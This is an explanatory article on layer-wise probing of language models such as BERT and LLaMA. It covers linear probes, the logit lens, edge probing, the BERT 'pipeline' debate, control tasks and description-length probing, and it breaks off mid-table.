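# Layer-wise probing of large language models and of BERT: where arithmetic, facts and reasoning become readable across depth and model size

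## What is layer-wise probing?

Layer-wise probing is a way of studying a language model through its intermediate results. The model computes its output in a series of steps, called layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers. Researchers test whether they can recover a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a statement is true, or what the answer to a sum is. They repeat the test at each layer and use the change in scores with depth as evidence for where in the model the property becomes available.

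*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces the method through a series of papers that began around 2015. They tested whether word classes, semantic roles or even sentence length could be extracted from the layers of a neural network. The work flourished between 2016 and 2019, and BERT, a Google model for analysing text, became the model studied most often after it was released. Later studies applied the same methods to LLaMA, Meta's family of text-generating models, and to its competitors.

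Researchers turned to probing partly because they distrusted test scores. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, points out that models passed the human baseline on two demanding language benchmarks within months of the benchmarks' release, though nobody considered the underlying problems solved. A correct answer alone doesn't show how a model reached it, since the model may have used a shortcut, such as labelling two sentences as contradictory whenever one of them contains a negation.

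### From a sentence to hidden states

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is" first splits it into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token in a table. These vectors, called embeddings, hold hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this point the vector for "is" would be the same in any sentence, apart from information about its position.

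The layers then modify the vectors. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector over "is" can take in something about "France". A small feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there:

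h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector for one token after layer ℓ. If one follows the additions back to the start, the hidden state after layer ℓ equals the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and writes to it. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. (The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. In BERT this step follows each addition, so there the picture of a plain sum is only approximate.)

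The word-prediction step, or output head, follows the last layer. It normalises the final hidden state at "is" and multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

For this sentence, a model with 32 layers, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, produces 33 vectors per token, counting the embedding, or 165 in all. These vectors are the inputs to layer-wise probing.

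### Encoders and decoders

In an encoder model such as BERT, attention lets each token's hidden state draw on the tokens on both sides of it. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of English to fill in masked words and to predict whether one sentence follows another. In a decoder model such as LLaMA, attention covers only the current token and those before it, and the model is trained to predict the next token.

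The difference affects what a hidden state can contain. In a decoder, the hidden state over "bank" is identical at every layer in "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", because the word that settles its meaning comes later. No probe at that position could tell the river bank from the financial one, however good the model. In BERT, the two states can differ from the first layer on. Studies of decoders therefore often read the last token of the input, the only position that can attend to the whole text.

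### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts the property of interest. For a yes-or-no property the usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h(ℓ) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. If p is above one half, the probe predicts "yes". The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies. For properties with more than two values, researchers use one set of weights per value and a softmax. For numerical quantities, they use linear regression.

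Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, followed a typical procedure with nine models of 18 to 40 layers. They ran labelled texts through a model, stored a vector from each layer, and trained a separate probe for every layer on 80% of the examples. The accuracy on the remaining 20% is the layer's score. Training minimises

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2n) Σ w²

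where y is the true label, 0 or 1, and n the number of examples. The first term punishes confident mistakes and the second keeps the weights small. The held-out fifth is essential. A hidden state in LLaMA 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so with a few hundred training examples a linear probe can usually fit any labels whatsoever, including random ones.

The language model stays frozen while the probe trains, so only the probe's weights change. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that training the language model further would let it rearrange its internal representations to suit the probing task.

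The researcher still has to decide which vector to give the probe. Tenney and colleagues used only the tokens inside the phrase to be labelled. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used the last token of each reasoning step, while other studies pool, for example by averaging over all tokens. This choice can determine the result. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), information about truthfulness concentrates in the exact tokens of the answer, so averaging over a long passage may dilute it. Even "after layer 14" is slightly ambiguous. As an example of where they extract vectors, Jin and colleagues give a normalisation step that in LLaMA sits halfway through a layer, between the attention and the MLP.

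A high score means that a weighted sum of the values in the hidden states can recover the property, at least for texts like those in the test set. The model may still not use that information. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Researchers have devised control tasks and interventions to narrow down these possibilities.

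### Reading a layer through the output head

The other common method trains nothing. It takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and applies the model's own word-prediction step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

W is the output matrix and norm is the final normalisation. Researchers often call this method the logit lens, a logit being a token's score before the softmax. The model's real output depends on h(ℓ) plus the updates of all later layers, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. The method was first tried in 2020 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI decoder, where its predictions move fairly steadily towards the model's final one.

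A high score here means that the hidden state already favours the right word in the format the output head uses, which is a narrower condition than the probe's. The readout can also test only for words that have a row in the output matrix, such as "Paris", and not for properties such as "this word is the object of the verb". At the last layer the readout is the model's output, so *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses the method on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, leaves that layer out of its averages.

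Low scores in early layers can be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the readout often gives gibberish there because the residual stream is not yet in the output format and may hold information, such as position, that is orthogonal to anything the output matrix picks up. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 32-layer decoder. In two other models, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They also measured a systematic bias towards certain vocabulary items that lasted until the end of the network. Their remedy is to train a correction for each layer, whereas the original readout needs no training.

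### One property, two layers

An invented example shows how the two methods can give different results. Suppose a decoder with six layers receives 1,000 prompts of the form "Is 374 odd or even? Answer:", half of them with odd numbers. A researcher trains a probe for parity on the last token at each layer, using 800 prompts, and tests it on the other 200. For the output-head readout, she checks whether "odd" or "even" gets the higher probability on the same 200 prompts. Guessing would score 50%.

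| Accuracy after layer | 0 (embedding) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 50% | 52% | 71% | 94% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Output-head readout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 58% | 84% | 96% |

The last token is a colon in every prompt, so at layer 0 it holds no information for the probe to find. By layer 3 the probe is nearly always right, but the readout is still at chance.

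The gap arises because the probe and the readout can use different directions. Leaving normalisation aside, the readout scores "odd" above "even" whenever (W_odd − W_even) · h(ℓ) is positive, where W_odd and W_even are the two words' rows in the output matrix. The readout is therefore a linear classifier like the probe, but its direction was fixed when the model was trained, while the probe's direction is free. Suppose layers 2 and 3 write parity along some direction a, positive for odd numbers and negative for even ones, and a is at right angles to W_odd − W_even. Training the probe recovers a, but parity has no effect on the readout, which gives "even" for every prompt because of some constant offset and is right half the time. Layers 4 to 6 then convert the information into the output format, and the readout's accuracy catches up with the probe's. Parity remains in the stream along a,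 so the probe's score hardly changes.

The table would look the same if layers 4 to 6 did not use direction a and instead computed parity again from the last digit. It therefore does not show that the model computes parity at layer 3 and outputs that result at layer 6.

The gap also appears in real models. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to multiple-choice analogy questions in Gemma-2-9B, a Google decoder. The probe's probability for the correct option typically rose at earlier layers than the readout's. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports a similar gap in a transformer for tables of data, where a probe recovered the result of simple arithmetic at layer 5 but the output-head readout converged on it only around layer 8.

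### Stating where something is

The same layer number can fall at different depths in different models. Layer 12 is the last layer of the smaller BERT, the middle of the larger one, and less than a third of the way through a 40-layer LLaMA. Comparisons therefore use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Numbering conventions still differ. Jin and colleagues count layers from 0, so their last layer has a relative depth slightly below 1. In a 12-layer model, a difference of one in the numbering changes every relative depth by 0.08.

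There is also more than one way to choose a location from a curve. The peak layer is the one with the highest score, which in the invented example is layer 4 for the probe (relative depth 0.67) and layer 6 for the readout (1.0). Another option is the first layer above a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the probe's location moves to layer 3 (0.5) and the readout's stays at layer 6. Jin and colleagues use a related measure, the jumping point, which is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. For the probe, that would be layer 2.

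An average layer uses the whole curve. One weights each layer by its contribution and computes

average layer = Σ ℓ · g(ℓ) / Σ g(ℓ)

where g(ℓ) could be the gain in score over the previous layer. This gives 2.5 for the probe (0.42) and 5.1 for the readout (0.85). Tenney and colleagues summarised BERT with two averages of this general kind. An average need not fall anywhere near a layer where something happens: if half the gain came at layer 1 and half at layer 6, the answer would be 3.5.

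So different criteria can put parity at layer 2, 2.5, 3 or 4 from the same row of the table, and none of them is wrong. The spread can be much wider in practice, because many curves rise quickly at first and then slowly. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe's F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, starts at 0.464, reaches roughly 0.75 by layer 10 and peaks at 0.7855 at layer 18. A threshold of 0.75 and the peak put the property some eight layers apart, although the scores differ by less than 0.04. Two papers that report different layers for a capability may therefore have measured the same curve and applied different criteria to it.

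### Why the location matters

Knowing where information becomes readable has some practical uses. If the answer is settled well before the last layer, a system could stop early and save computation, and Jin and colleagues cite work that does so. To change a model's behaviour, engineers sometimes add a direction found by a probe to the hidden states, and they have to choose a layer at which to add it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) discusses this use alongside measurement.

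Knowing where information is readable can also help explain why a model fails. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a linear classifier could separate true from false statements in the early to middle layers, but the signal later faded or stopped being linearly readable. If that holds more generally, a model may have the right information and still give a false answer, and a lie detector attached to the last layer would be reading the wrong layer.

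## What did probing find in the layers of BERT?

In 2019 Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT's layers make different kinds of linguistic information available in roughly the order that older text-analysis programs produced it. Those programs, since displaced by neural networks, usually worked as a pipeline. One component labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser used the labels to work out the grammar of the sentence. Further components picked out names, established who did what to whom, and matched pronouns with the people or things they stand for. BERT has no separate components for these tasks, only a stack of layers with the same design. The 2019 claim was soon widely repeated, and several groups tested it between 2020 and 2022.

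### Edge probing

The tasks and the probe came from an earlier study, *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which put eight standard tasks of linguistic analysis into one format. The probe receives one or two spans (stretches of consecutive tokens) and predicts a label for the single span or for the relation between the two. The method is called "edge probing" because the structure of a sentence can be treated as a graph that connects spans, with each label belonging to one edge.

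| Task | Example, spans in brackets | Label | F1, embeddings only | F1, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a global [brand] | noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | it [is a global brand] | verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | [Atmosphere] is always [fun] | subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | the important thing about [Disney] | organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | [Mary] [pushed] John | agent | 76.5 | 92.3 |
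| Proto-roles | [Mary] [pushed] John | aware of the event | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Coreference | about [Disney] is that [it] is | same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Relations | The [burst] has been caused by water hammer [pressure] | cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

The scores are for BERT-large, the 24-layer version. The "embeddings only" column shows how the probe scored when it received layer 0, which represents the words without their context. The word alone is nearly enough to identify parts of speech and entities, while context adds 18 points for constituents and 26 for relations.

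This nonlinear probe takes a weighted average of the vectors inside each span, joins the averages and passes them through a small two-layer network. BERT is frozen and the probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through BERT's attention. The probe is also given the correct spans, while a parser has to find them, so their scores aren't comparable.

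### Centre of gravity and expected layer

The obvious way to locate a task would be to train one probe per layer and look for the best. Tenney, Das and Pavlick decided against this because the information about a span may lie spread over several layers, and because later layers may discard some of it. They let the probe read many layers at once, with a technique from ELMo, an earlier language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. For token i, the probe's input is

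h_i = γ Σ s(ℓ) · h_i(ℓ), summed over layers ℓ = 0 to L

The mixing weights s(ℓ) come from a softmax over one trainable number per layer. The factor γ rescales the result. Training adjusts the weights together with the probe, and afterwards they indicate which layers the probe relied on. Their average position is the centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

The other measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. One sees layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, the next layers 0 to 2, and so on to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is

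Δ(ℓ) = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ−1)

The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers from 1 to L, weighted by these gains: Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ). This is roughly the layer at which an example first becomes predictable. It excludes examples that are already predictable at layer 0 and those that are not predictable at any layer.

Suppose a model with four layers gives these results on some task (the numbers are invented, and the weight on layer 0 is small enough to round to zero):

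| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cumulative score | 60 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Gain | – | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The centre of gravity is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.9. The expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 30 = 1.4. The first measure therefore places the task near the top of the model, and the second places the same task near the bottom.

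Two thirds of the gain comes at layer 1, from examples that need only a little context, and this lowers the expected layer. The mixing weights come from a probe that can read every layer but must use the same weights for easy and hard examples. If layer 3 has the information for the hard examples and still has what the easy ones need, the probe performs best by weighting layer 3 heavily.

BERT-large shows the same gap on a larger scale. For many tasks the biggest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since many examples can be guessed from shallow statistics, while the difficult ones may not be resolved until much later layers. The earlier edge-probing study by Tenney, Xia and colleagues had already found that shortcuts can recover much of a model's performance. Letting a probe on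 ELMo's word vectors use two neighbouring tokens on each side closed 79% of the gap to the full model. On relations, a plain list of the words in the sentence recovered more than 70% of what ELMo added, because a word like "caused" reveals the answer.

### The order of the tasks

By both measures, parts of speech became readable first in BERT-large, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in the 12-layer BERT-base. Grammar became readable before meaning, as in a language-processing pipeline.

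Three of the eight tasks are missing from that list or fit it badly. The paper's abstract places entities between parsing and semantic roles, but the two measures give different results for them. The probe labels many of the examples correctly by layer 1, which gives a low expected layer, whereas the mixing weights are slightly larger for high layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the upper layers may help with finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or to a political territory.

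Proto-roles and relations have no clear location in BERT's layers. Their mixing weights were close to uniform, and their scores kept rising through nearly all the layers. Even weights on layers 0 to 24 would give a centre of gravity of 12, the same as a sharp peak at layer 12, so the paper also reports how far each set of weights departs from uniform. The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for semantic tasks were generally more spread out. The paper leaves open whether BERT represents these semantic properties poorly or whether they are inherently harder to localise.

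*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found a similar spread with a different method. It selected the neurons most useful for a task from the whole network and counted how many came from each layer. These neurons came from all layers of BERT but from fewer layers of the other models it examined.

The probe labelled 89% of the words with the correct part of speech at layer 0, before BERT had processed any context. The expected layer leaves these words out, so the finding that parts of speech come first describes only the remaining tenth or so, the words whose class depends on their neighbours.

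The important layers for a task lay at about the same relative depth in both model sizes, which the paper calls a "stretching effect". So a task centred on layer 6 of BERT-base would be expected around layer 12 of BERT-large. The tasks were spread over the larger model's full depth, not confined to its first 12 layers. Google trained both models on the same texts with the same objectives, so the comparison is weak evidence about other model families. In ELMo, the first recurrent layer had the largest weight for every task, so the weights showed no ordering of tasks by layer.

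### "He smoked Toronto"

The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues tracked the cumulative probes' predictions through BERT-base for the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", which continues with baseball statistics. At first the entity probe labelled "toronto" as a place. By layers 2 to 3, the semantic-role probe had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked, and over layers 3 to 7 the entity label changed from place to organisation, meaning the team. In the pipeline, entity recognition would have finished before semantic role labelling began.

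In another sentence, "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. They changed the part of speech to proper noun over layers 3 to 5, the entity type to organisation over layers 4 to 5, and the role to agent between layers 6 and 9. This time the changes followed the order of the pipeline, although each replaced an earlier wrong answer.

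The authors interpret the Toronto case as a low-level decision revised in light of a higher-level one. The timing is equally consistent with the word "playoffs" causing both changes. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the role information and checking whether the entity label still changed. Amnesic probing, a later method, removes a property in this way and checks the effect on the model's own predictions. The sentences are also atypical, because a filter selected those with at least two labels on which the probes were uncertain across layers.

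### Surface, syntax and meaning

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion from different tasks. They used ten tests of whole sentences in three groups. The surface tests cover the sentence's length and which words it contains. The syntactic tests cover the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of top-level phrases and whether the word order is intact. The semantic tests cover the tense, the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object, whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original, and whether two coordinated clauses have been swapped. For each layer of BERT-base, they trained a separate classifier on the hidden state at the special marker that opens every input.

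| Group | Test | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Surface | Word content | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | Tree depth | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Syntactic | Top-level phrases | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Syntactic | Word order | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Semantic | Tense | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
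| Semantic | Subject number | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Semantic | Object number | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Semantic | Replaced word | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Semantic | Swapped clauses | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarise this as surface information at the bottom, syntactic in the middle and semantic at the top. The results support the first part well, since both surface tests peak by layer 4 and then fall steeply. The line between syntax and semantics is much less clear. The average peak is layer 7.3 for the syntactic tests and 8.6 for the semantic ones, and the two ranges overlap, since the semantic test for subject number peaks at layer 6, three layers below the syntactic test for word order. Tense scores best at layer 9, but its score varies by no more than half a point from layer 5 to layer 12, so the peak is almost meaningless.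 Only one semantic test, the replaced word, peaks at the top.

The same study also tested an untrained BERT with random weights. At layer 12, it scored 21 points higher than the trained model on sentence length, which suggests that training replaces some simple information with more complex information. Several peaks move when measured by the difference between trained and untrained scores. Subject number moves from layer 6 to layer 9, top-level phrases from layer 7 to layers 9 and 10, and object number from layer 7 to layer 1. *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) later proposed looking for the layers where information first emerges instead of the layer with the highest score.

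In one experiment, Jawahar and colleagues found that the layer at which a classifier could solve the same grammatical task depended on the difficulty of the sentence. The classifier used the hidden state at a masked verb to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. This is harder when a noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". Without any such noun, the score was already 94.4 at layer 4 and hardly rose after that. With one, it was 53.0 at layer 4 and peaked at 75.7 at layer 8. With four, where the subject and verb were 13 words apart on average, the score was highest at layer 9 but still below 50.

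### Context length as a confound

If distance alone can raise a task's expected layer, two tasks may have different expected layers because the distances in their datasets differ. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend tested this in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021), using BERT-base and seven of the eight edge-probing tasks. They left out parts of speech, where the span is always a single token. For each example they measured the context length, from the start of the earliest span to the end of the latest. They trained the probes on the full data as before, but computed the expected layer separately for short, medium and long examples.

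Including longer examples raised the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But dependencies had the higher expected layer when all the entity examples had a length of 3 to 5 and all the dependency examples had a length of 9 or more.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expected layer for entities is 3 in short examples and 5 in long ones, and the corresponding layers for dependencies are 2 and 4. If 90% of the entity examples are short, the average for entities is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2. If only 30% of the dependency examples are short, the average for dependencies is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4. Dependencies then appear to come later than entities, although they come one layer earlier at either length. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

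The remedy is to give both tasks the same mix of lengths. For tasks t₁ and t₂, Slobodkin and colleagues compute

Σ [E(layer | c, t₂) − E(layer | c, t₁)] · P(c | t₁), summed over length ranges c

which is the difference in expected layer if t₂ had the lengths of t₁. For one pair of tasks this shrank the difference by 86%, from about 0.85 of a layer to 0.12. For another it made the difference more than 50 times as large, a change of 1.24 layers. Some pairs changed places.

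The paper's best-known figure is that choosing suitable lengths can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. The data still rule out 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings, and the count of 196 includes rankings from extreme datasets, such as one in which every entity is long and every coreference link is short. Some of the order also holds when length is controlled, since semantic roles had a higher expected layer than constituents in every range of lengths, as the pipeline account predicts.

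Controlling for the distance between words also removes a real feature of coreference. Pronouns often stand far from their antecedents, so a dataset with many long coreference links isn't a faulty sample, and on ordinary text coreference may well become readable in later layers than dependencies. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the earlier measurements but object to the explanation that a task becomes readable late because it is semantic. If it becomes readable late because its words are far apart, the old pipeline is the wrong model of what BERT does.

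### Other languages, and a closer look at parts of speech

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis for Dutch. They compared two 12-layer models: BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Across four tasks, both models showed roughly the same order as the English BERT. For parts of speech and for dependencies, they used two datasets each, one from Wikipedia and one from newspapers, and the mixing weights for the two were nearly identical. This is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on the choice of corpus, but it doesn't rule out an effect of context length, which could be similar in both.

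The multilingual model's weights always peaked at an earlier layer than BERTje's. Both models have the same number of layers, so relative depth can't explain the difference. The paper suggests that a model with many languages and a large vocabulary has to start converting its states back into specific words sooner. It does not test this, but the shift means that training data can change the layer where a task's weights peak even when the architecture stays the same.

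They then looked at individual words in the part-of-speech task. 85% of the test words were labelled correctly by all 26 probes, one for each of the 13 sets of hidden states in each model. On the remaining 1,720 words, scores changed across layers in different ways for different word classes, so a single "part-of-speech layer" averages over several patterns. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Verbs kept improving for longer than nouns. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in later layers, and probes in the second half of the network more often confused nouns with adjectives. For example, probes on BERTje labelled the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") correctly in the early layers, as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly again at layer 6 and at the end.

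Even the finding that parts of speech are readable in early layers depends partly on the method. A deep layer may have lost some of the word's identity, and a probe on that layer alone will then score worse, even if the layer has more information from context than any layer before it. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) corrected for this by measuring only what a layer adds to the word embedding, and found that properties such as part of speech are accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. The correction matters most for single-layer probes like those of Jawahar and colleagues. It matters less for cumulative scoring, because those probes always have access to the embedding.

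The choice of labels also affects the results. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) showed this by probing for three of the competing schemes for semantic roles, PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet, in English and German. It also extracted proto-roles from BERT, contrary to earlier reports. The finding that semantic roles come after dependencies therefore applies to one annotation scheme, and roles could appear at different layers under another.

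### What remains of the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) made the most direct challenge when they re-examined both 2019 studies in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* A layer-wise score averages over the token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed used to start that training. Their probe, GridLoc, takes these into account along with the layer. They concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". They found linguistic structure in BERT, but the regularities they detected with GridLoc were stronger than the separation by layers, and they doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

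This criticism goes further than the length control of Slobodkin and colleagues, which corrects the comparison between layers but still treats the layer as the right unit. The original measurements still hold despite both criticisms. On the standard datasets, parts of speech become readable earlier in BERT than coreference when averaged over examples, and the Dutch results make it unlikely that this order is specific to one English model. Information tends to become readable later when it depends on distant words than when it depends on the word itself or its close neighbours.

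The studies don't support the stronger versions of the claim. No layer or block of layers is reserved for semantics. Information about proto-roles and relations is spread over nearly the whole network, and most of the semantic sentence tests peak at about the same layers as the syntactic ones. The studies also don't show that later layers take the finished output of earlier ones, as a pipeline would. Neighbouring tasks in the order, such as entities and dependencies, are often less than a layer or two apart, and changing the dataset or the measure can reverse them.

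## What can a probe's score show about a model?

The studies of BERT compared layers by how well a probe could predict a property from their hidden states. These comparisons may not support conclusions about BERT itself, for two reasons. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using the hidden states for little more than the identity of each word. And even if the hidden states encode the property in a form that a probe can easily read, later layers may not use it. These two possibilities need separate tests, because settling one does not help settle the other.

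### Control tasks

Suppose a probe meets the word "walk" many times in training, usually with the label "verb". It can then label "walk" correctly in the test set even if the hidden state reveals nothing except which word this is. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always count as a determiner. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. This is the control task, and

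selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their probes read the first recurrent layer of ELMo and chose between 45 labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe has about a million weights, against 46,000 for the linear one. The extra weights raise accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 21 points on the random ones. The large probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe of this size can learn almost any labelling of words. Cutting the hidden units to 10 barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way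 to restrain a probe, but it left selectivity at 4.1.

A more complex probe can be the better choice even when its selectivity is low. On the task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a non-linear probe scored 92.3 and the simplest probe 89.0. The non-linear probe scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang still allow for using such a probe here, because the simpler one may be unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

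Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scores 97.2 on parts of speech and its second layer 96.6, but selectivity is 26.0 for the first and 31.4 for the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that this helps the probe guess the part of speech. Their explanation is plausible, but the higher selectivity doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The whole gain comes from the control task, where accuracy drops from 71.2 to 65.2, while accuracy on the real labels falls by 0.6. A layer that encoded word identity less clearly would become more selective even if it represented parts of speech no better, so a selectivity curve is hard to interpret without the two accuracy curves.

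In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. They argue that knowing a language consists partly of memorising words, so there is no reason to favour probes that are bad at memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random labels, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. This result conflicted with the paper's other tests. The random labels depend on word identity, which hidden states contain, so a high score on them doesn't come from the probe alone.

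High selectivity rules out only one alternative explanation for a probe's score, which is that the probe can fit arbitrary labels. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far in taking it to mean that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. A probe for truth might score well because false statements in the dataset contain more negations, and a control task with random labels would not reveal this.

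Control tasks are still used for parts of speech, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one in the same way. Control tasks are harder to apply to whole statements. A word recurs many times in a corpus, so a probe can learn its random label in the training set and reproduce it in the test set. A statement such as "Paris is in France" normally occurs once, so if statements are given random labels, every probe scores at chance on the test set, however much it can memorise.

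Some recent work on large models avoids the problem by using probes with little capacity to memorise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses the difference between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of prompts as its direction, and applies it to other data without further training. It compares the result with the spread of scores from each of two controls, one with shuffled labels and one with random directions. The spread matters because a score of 70% is strong evidence if the control scores vary by 2 points around 50%, but weak evidence if they vary by 15.

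### Description length

A probe may reach the same accuracy on two layers but need far more examples on one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the score by measuring how many bits Alice needs to send a set of labels to Bob, when both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels. In online coding, Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has the full set.

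A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits if p is 0.9. The total is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label), summed over all labels after the first block

where K is the number of possible labels and t₁ the size of the first block. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time. A probe that learns slowly makes poor predictions for the early blocks, and the total stays high even if the probe is excellent in the end.

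They applied this to ELMo's part-of-speech task and its control task, with a non-linear probe:

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

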